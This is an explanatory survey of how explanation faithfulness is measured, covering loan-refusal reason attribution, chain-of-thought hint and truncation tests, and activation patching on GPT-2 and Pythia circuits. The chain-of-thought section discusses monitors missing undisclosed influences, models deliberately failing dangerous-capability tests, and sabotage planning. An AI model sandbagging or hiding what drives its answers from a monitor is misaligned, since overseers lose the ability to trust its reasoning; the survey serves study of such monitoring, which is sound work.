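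Shanklin and colleagues consider two other accounts of the disagreement. The metrics might measure the same quantity imperfectly, but the example with four features is evidence against this. Or the metrics might reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, which they reject because all eight metrics compare an explanation's claim with the model's outputs. That argument is weaker, because the formula covers only criteria of this kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, and who would test it by replacing activations, has a standard that the formula cannot express. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this view is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation they studied.

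### Reasons for refusing a loan

Their main case shows how far a purpose can settle these choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The duty also applies when a complex model makes the decision.

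In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile that would have been approved. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

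Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to maximising a faithfulness score. The comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. Each comparison records how far the score falls and what share of the named factors it replaced, and the aggregation rule is the correlation between these two numbers. A group $D$ out of $m$ factors has a probability proportional to

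$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}.$$

With four factors, for example, the test is twice as likely to replace a given single factor as a given pair.

Choosing the comparison distribution thus involves two decisions, which reference profile to use and how to weight the groups. Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons for the choice of reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so applicants should be compared with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to show people where they fell short, which favours a profile close to the boundary over one that would pass easily.

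The choice of reference profile can change which input counts as the main reason. Suppose each percentage point of credit card use adds 0.05 to the log-odds and each missed payment adds 0.5. An applicant uses 50% of the available credit and has missed two payments. Compared with a barely approved profile at 40% and no missed payments, card use contributes 0.5 and missed payments contribute 1.0. Compared with a very strong profile at 10%, card use contributes 2.0 and becomes the main reason. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the boundary, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. The rules don't clearly forbid such a reference. They prescribe no single method, and their other example method uses the average of all applicants.

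The weighting of the groups remains open because it determines how to divide an effect that several factors produce together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the credit history and the card use, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card use figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

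Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for a penalty they cause together. Dividing joint effects avoids counting them twice, but the notice is also meant to educate, which is a reason to point out the most consequential correction. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that decides between these aims, and they leave the justification of the assessment and aggregation rules to future work.

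## Tests of a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this text, called a chain of thought, as safety evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies already monitor it to detect misbehaviour. The reasoning can reveal things that the answer can't. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, for example, its wrong answers may look like honest mistakes, and only the reasoning could show that they weren't.

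A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers check this with two kinds of perturbation. In the first, they change the prompt, usually by adding a hint, and if the answer changes, they see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the second, they change the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short, and see whether the answer changes.

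### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contained worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed this bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them and never mentioned the examples.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young kept only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option, and a judge model decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The score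 is

$$F=\frac{\text{answer changes to the hinted option that the reasoning acknowledges}}{\text{all answer changes to the hinted option}}.$$

According to Young, Chen's team found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own results, pooled over all 12 models, varied widely by hint type:

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Cases scored | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
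| Consistency | The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in the question's data lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone took it from a confidential answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed few answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

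The overall score was 69.7%, but the unethical hint counts five times as much as the consistency hint in that average because it changed five times as many answers. If each hint counted equally, the average would be 63.3%. A tester who used only the first three hints would have reported about 57%, and one who used only the last three about 77%.

In general, suppose hint type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the trials, changes the answer in a share $s_i$ of them, and gets acknowledged in a share $f_i$ of those changes. Then

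$$F=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i s_i}.$$

The tester chooses $w_i$, but $s_i$ depends on the model. Suppose two models each see 100 professor hints and 100 grader hints, and both acknowledge 20% of the professor hints they follow and 90% of the grader hints they follow. If the first model follows 40 professor hints and 10 grader hints, it scores $(8+9)/50=34\%$. If the second follows 10 professor hints and 40 grader hints, it scores $(2+36)/50=76\%$. The gap comes entirely from which hints they follow. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to ignore professor hints, without making its reasoning any more informative.

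A single model's acknowledgment rate also varies by hint type. In Young's tests, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy hints that changed its answer and 96.4% of the grader hints. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest overall rate, 84.9%, but acknowledged only 16.7% of the consistency hints.

### Wording, judges and questions

Hints of the same type can also be presented differently, which may affect the scores. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a report from an AI evaluation organisation, cites an earlier Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that evaluation, the sycophancy hint scored 60% and a "reward hacking" hint, a piece of grading code that gave away the answer, scored 0%. In Young's results, the grader hint scored higher than the sycophancy hint. Young tested different models, but also described the grader in plain English instead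 of showing code. METR also found that such scores were sensitive to small changes in how the prompt presented the clue.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's replication, almost twice the original 39%. Young suggests three possible reasons: more explicit wording, changes to the model in the meantime, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge can change the ranking of the hints even when the transcripts stay the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used a main judge that required the reasoning to depend on the hint. A second procedure first searched for key phrases, such as a professor's opinion, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Switching to this procedure raised the sycophancy score from 53.9% to 97.3%, the highest of the five hint types, and lowered the metadata score to 60.4%, the lowest. Young concludes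 that a single faithfulness number is not an objective property of a model.

Studies also use different questions. *CRoS* (2026) selects questions that the model answers correctly and adds hints towards wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) selects problems that the model gets wrong and adds hints towards the right answer, so for any one model the two sets do not overlap. The difference could be very important, because Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

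Hints towards the right answer can also produce misleading results, because a model may correct its mistake without using the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a hint test, such corrections would count as hint-driven, and the reasoning would be marked unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

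Bürger and colleagues correct for this by sampling many responses. If the model gives the target answer with probability $p_1$ when the prompt contains the hint and $p_0$ when it doesn't, then the hint must have influenced at least a share

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the target answers. With $p_1=0.5$ and $p_0=0.4$, this share is 20%. The reasoning should then mention the hint in at least 20% of the target answers, and a lower rate shows a failure. The calculation assumes that adding the hint doesn't make the model more likely to reach the answer without being influenced by it.

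When a model usually ignores a clue, there are few cases to score, and those cases may be unusual. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. The model might, for instance, use a clue mainly when it makes the answer obvious, which is also when the model least needs to write about it. METR therefore added instructions that pushed the models to use the clues. This reduced the selection problem, but METR acknowledges that the instructions may also have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

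Hint tests do not measure how often unmentioned influences occur in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for these influences without inserting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The study found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

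### Changes to the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and edited the reasoning. They took a model with 175 billion parameters, collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
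- They had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and again let the original model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these percentages to get 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The written calculation had clearly influenced its answer.

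The next table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The scores for cuts and mistakes run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the edit.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
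| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model scores 0.02 on ARC Easy and 0.44 on AQuA. An even mix of the two would give 0.23, and a mix with nine ARC Easy questions for each AQuA question would give about 0.06. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. Their results on addition problems support this, since models of a given size relied on reasoning less when the problems were easier. On seven of the eight main tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. A score from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable model would score on the same questions.

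The results also depend on the choice of edits. A single model generated the mistakes, and Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of them plausible. If the model being tested corrects a mistake, the answer stays the same and the test counts the reasoning as unused, even though the model used it to find the mistake. Rewording left accuracy almost unchanged on most tasks, which is evidence against useful information being hidden in the exact phrasing. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

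If a model gives the same answer however much of its written reasoning is cut, this shows only that it didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer. The reasoning could still accurately describe how the model would solve the problem. Reasoning that does determine the answer could also leave out something else that influenced it. Lanham and colleagues accept both points and present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

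### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests measure whether a model reports a known edit, not whether its reasoning matches its computation. Any short text must leave out some influences, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

Hint tests on three small models found that at least 80% of the hint-driven answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Replacing this reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. When an answer changed, the reasoning was faithful by this standard, because the answer depended on it.

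They also sampled many responses to each prompt and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-driven responses would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k=16$, and they take this as evidence that the written reasoning is incomplete. But if each response has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses is $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$. Someone who monitors a deployed model usually sees one response, so the 13% is the relevant figure. For the small models, taking more samples hardly raised the chance with metadata hints and visual markers.

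Their best evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning it produces. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c),$$

averaged over questions. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though $c_h$ never mentioned the hint. The hint had changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, so the reasoning was more than an excuse made up afterwards. Their judge for detecting mentions was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but the results of the dots test held when they kept only reasoning that contained no hint words.

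This refutes the claim that such reasoning is irrelevant to the answer, but a monitor would still miss a hint that biases the reasoning without appearing in it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* tried to separate hint-driven from genuine reasoning with a standard faithfulness metric. The metric scored 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rate the hint-driven reasoning as more faithful. The genuine reasoning came from problems the models could solve and the hint-driven reasoning from problems they couldn't, which may explain part of the reversal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that training a model to do better on one such metric doesn't consistently improve its score on others.

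### Cases where the model needs its reasoning

METR replies that most of the hint results come from hints a model can use without thinking. Planning sabotage is much harder than copying an answer, so a model would probably have to work out the plan in writing. Tests relevant to safety should therefore use hints that require reasoning.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder clues, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't decode without reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither wrote out the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Under a stricter definition,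 which required the models to state in their reasoning that they were using a clue, they were unreliable even on difficult clues.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared easy and hard hints within each of 11 newer models. A hard hint might give the answer as the letter numbered $(X+D) \bmod 4$, counting from $A=0$. If $X=23$ and $D=3$, dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C. With easy hints, models chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With hard hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

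The results also depend on the choice of questions. Dhoot and Hao kept only questions that the model could usually, or at least sometimes, answer correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved the rate at which the model followed hard hints, probably because some of the apparent following had been guesswork. They also point out that a low rate doesn't show whether a model was unable to decode a hint or just less inclined to follow it. Whether a hint requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models tested had to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

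Bürger and colleagues show that a model's written reasoning can fail to disclose what influenced its answer, even when the model needs to reason to answer correctly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients with thyroid disease and asked for one of ten diagnoses. They deleted one fact at a time, rather than adding a hint, and compared 1,000 or more responses with and without that fact. They scored only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning and where the fact raised its chance with reasoning by more than 8 percentage points. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry about thyroid hormone treatment influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either fact as an influence in its reasoning.

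The model might have reasoned about other symptoms and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and added the fact to the prompt just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the original effect for sex and 14% for the treatment entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, even though the model did not give the fact as a reason there.

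METR had already warned that simple influences, such as a job applicant's membership of a protected group, might not show up in the reasoning. A patient's sex is a similarly simple influence, so the thyroid results don't contradict METR's findings on difficult clues. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes reliable evidence when a behaviour requires the model to take many consecutive steps specific to that behaviour. They tested models of up to 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, and leave it to future work to measure which dangerous behaviours meet this condition.

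## Replacing internal activations to find what matters

In the thyroid experiments, a patient's sex affected the diagnosis through reasoning that almost never presented it as an influence. The written text can't show where in the network such an influence travels. Researchers find out by replacing activations, as in the example that moved the Colosseum to Paris, and measuring how the output changes. The result depends on both which activation they replace and the value they replace it with.

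Much of this work uses one test case, the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 and traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name into the output.

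### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as a comparison of three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a changed prompt. For example, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
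3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

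If LD is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after patching one head, patching that head restores $1.5/6=25\%$ of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Repeating the patched run for every head shows which heads matter.

Patching also works in the other direction, with corrupted activations copied into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which of them are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse shows which are necessary to maintain it. Suppose the output needs signals from both component A and component B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour,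 but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. GPT-2 contains something like this second arrangement, because backup heads take over when a researcher disables a name mover head. One study found that such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30% of what the original head normally does.

The corrupted prompt also determines what patching can find, since only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts will show an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the indirect-object prompt, three of which look like this for the sentence about Mary and John:

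| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | John, now the second name | The answer's identity and its position |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | John, still the first name | The answer's identity only |
| Alice and Bob …, Carol gave | None, as no name repeats | Everything relevant to the task |

None of these corruptions would reveal the components that recognise the text as English, because all the prompts are in English.

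### Five replacement values

Researchers use five main replacement values in ablations:

- Zero.
- The mean of the component's activations over a dataset.
- Gaussian noise, usually added to the numbers that represent the key words at the input, from where it spreads to later activations.
- A resampled value, taken from the model's run on another prompt.
- The constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced this method.

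To see how they differ, suppose a component outputs 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, so its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1. A later part of the model, the reader, passes this number on if it is above 3 and otherwise outputs 0. Both values are above 3, so in normal use the reader always passes them on. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, three times the component's own. The last column gives the average squared error in the reader's output.

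| Replacement | Effect on the reader | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always off | 26 |
| Noise added | Off 26% of the time | 10.8 |
| Resampled, 4 or 6 | Always on, right half the time | 2 |
| Mean, 5 | Always on, never exactly right | 1 |
| Best constant, here also 5 | Always on, never exactly right | 1 |

Replacing the component's output with zero breaks the reader, so the component looks vital. This tests whether the rest of the model needs the output at all, including the constant 5, which carries no information about the prompt. Using the mean keeps the reader working and removes only the variation of plus or minus 1, so it shows how much the model relies on that variation. Resampling keeps the variation but cuts its link to the current prompt, so it shows whether it matters which prompt the value came from. Its error is larger than the mean's because a wrong value can push the reader's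 output in the wrong direction. Causal scrubbing, a fuller test of a hypothesis about a network, builds on resampling. Noise measures how well the model performs when the signal is unreliable, and the result depends on the noise level. The best constant shows how well the model could do if the component's output carried no information about the prompt.

Mean ablation and resampling preserve information that is the same across the dataset, so the choice of dataset affects what they remove. If every prompt ends just before a name, for example, averaging preserves the information that a name comes next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* therefore recommends zero ablation for researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the right one.

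### Noise and new names point to different heads

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the indirect-object prompt, adding strong Gaussian noise to the second "John" or replacing that word with "Mary". They patched each head in turn, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. The table shows how many heads of the known circuit they found when they measured the effect as a change in the right answer's probability.

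| Heads in the circuit | Found with new name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Heads that suppress the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers, which lower the right answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but the two sets of six differed. With noise, another head that helps detect the repeated name appeared to hurt performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps.

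The difference also affected a prominent claim about where models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with noise on 145 pairs of factual prompts and again found a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peak.

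They suspect that noise puts the model into internal states it never meets in ordinary use. In one experiment that supports this, restoring the clean values of the heads that suppress the repeated name brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean level on the recovery scale after a name change, but only to 0.49 after noise. They recommend word replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

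Even with word replacement, the results depend on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while replacing the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique. The results also depend on the score. If three unrelated names replace the originals, the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.0005. A negative name mover can't lower it much further, so a test based on probability misses such heads. The logit difference still detects them because it can fall below zero.

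### Six choices behind one score

Kevin Wang and colleagues scored the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the remaining logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The result was 87%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six choices that define such an ablation. The last column shows what Kevin Wang and colleagues chose for their test.

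| Choice | Options | Indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to cut | A unit's whole output, one connection between two units, or a full path | Whole output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, resampled | Mean |
| Positions in the text | All, or specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
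| What to ablate | The circuit or everything else | Everything else |

The paper compares seven earlier studies, and no two of them made the same six choices.

It then varies the choices for the indirect-object circuit. Cutting individual connections instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores. Resampling activations gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean, and ablating at all positions in the text also lowered the scores. Some combinations produced scores above 100%, where the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others produced scores below 0%, where it favoured the wrong name. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis is to cut connections at those positions, which gave a median score well over 100%.

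The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives $2.5/2.5=100\%$. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Kevin Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides the variation between prompts. Scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

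A second circuit in the paper shows that resampling can insert information as well as remove it. The task is to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When the researchers ablated the whole model with mean values, it was right about a third of the time, as random guessing would be. With resampled values its accuracy was 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport. A circuit that scores 10% would therefore be below the baseline set by mean values but above the one set by resampling.

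Even in a perfectly understood network, the correct circuit depends on how activations are replaced. The paper examines a tiny, hand-built network that calculates what share of the characters so far are an "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this network and concluded that they missed some of the correct connections. But the algorithms used resampling, while the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. All three algorithms were perfect when judged against a list that assumed resampling.

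### When the replacement value changes a finding

These differences can affect the conclusions as well as the scores. In two studies from 2026, checking the findings with more than one replacement value gave different answers.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output D. They divided words into four bands by frequency and added a mixed control condition. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits in total. To extract a circuit, they removed every connection that could be replaced with a resampled value while hardly changing the output.

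The circuits for different bands shared somewhat fewer connections than circuits for the same band. To test whether this mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the core of connections common to all five conditions, added the connections unique to one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition's prompts and on the others. If the added connections were specialised, they should help more on their own condition's prompts. The table shows how much more they helped there, in percentage points calculated from the reported gains.

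| Model | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none with mean values (p ≥ 0.093), and it nearly disappeared with zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from resampling rather than real specialisation.

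The table leaves open whether the advantage is real. In the three larger models, the advantage was two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling, but it was not statistically significant because the results varied more. Zero ablation reduced these models almost to chance, and the extra connections raised accuracy by less than half a point on any prompts, so there was little room for a difference. In the smallest model, adding connections under zero ablation lowered accuracy. Only Pythia-160M clearly shows no advantage, because the extra connections added 12.7 points both on their own prompts and on the others. A researcher who had used only resampling would have reported the advantage as established in all five models.

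The study's main finding is more reliable. Under resampling, the extra connections improved accuracy on other bands by 10 to 73 percentage points, so most of their benefit was general. The study also measured how much the results depend on which connections the tester cuts. When units in the common core kept all their outgoing connections, not just those in the core, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

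In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, science questions and the indirect-object task, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They found the circuits with two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate which units matter. For each task, they set its own circuit to zero, then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy. If circuits are specific, removing a task's own circuit should reduce accuracy more. They then repeated the tests using mean values instead of zeros.

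| Circuits made of | Extra damage, zero | Extra damage, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and whole blocks, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The findings held with either replacement. Circuits made of large units were barely specific, while circuits made of neurons were clearly specific. For the large units, accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97. Some individual results changed. In the two Llama models, for example, the measured importance of the neuron circuits from RelP fell from about 0.48 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

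The outcomes probably differ partly because the effects differ in size. A shift of a few points could erase an advantage of 2 points but not a gap of more than 20 points between neurons and large units. Li and Subramani also replaced only the circuit and left most of the model intact, whereas the Pythia study replaced between about 70% and 97% of all connections, which gives the replacement values far more influence. Li and Subramani tried only one alternative and list resampling as another option they did not test, so their findings could still change under resampling.

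### What the average hides

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is an average over prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. They measured the difference between the full model's predictions $p$ and the circuit's predictions $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

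where $i$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and becomes large when the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that the model considers likely.

They tested three published circuits. One was for the indirect-object task. Another was for a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16". The third was for a docstring task, in which the model names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they scored a million pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a second prompt that supplied the resampled activations.

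They paired each clean prompt with a second prompt in two ways. Free pairing allowed any second prompt. Matched pairing followed the original studies, so in the indirect-object task the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names.

| Task and pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
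| Indirect object, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than, free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit looks good on average, but its worst result is 15 times its mean. Switching from free pairs to matched pairs, a milder distribution, lowers the mean by a factor of almost nine but the maximum by a factor of less than two.

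The worst prompts look ordinary. In the worst free pair, Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The full model answered "Tiffany", while the circuit, with activations from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, answered "them". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If such sentences are rare in a test set, the failure will barely affect the average. The greater-than circuit was much more robust. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's.

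They defend free pairing because the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't mention places or objects. If the explanation is complete, changing the places and objects outside the circuit should do no harm. However, the original researchers found their circuit with the place and object held constant. A fair reading of their claim is that the circuit picks the right name while the rest of the model processes the rest of the sentence as usual. Free pairing tests a stronger claim, and the poor scores in the free rows count mainly against that one. The matched maximum of 8.83 counts against the original claim as well.

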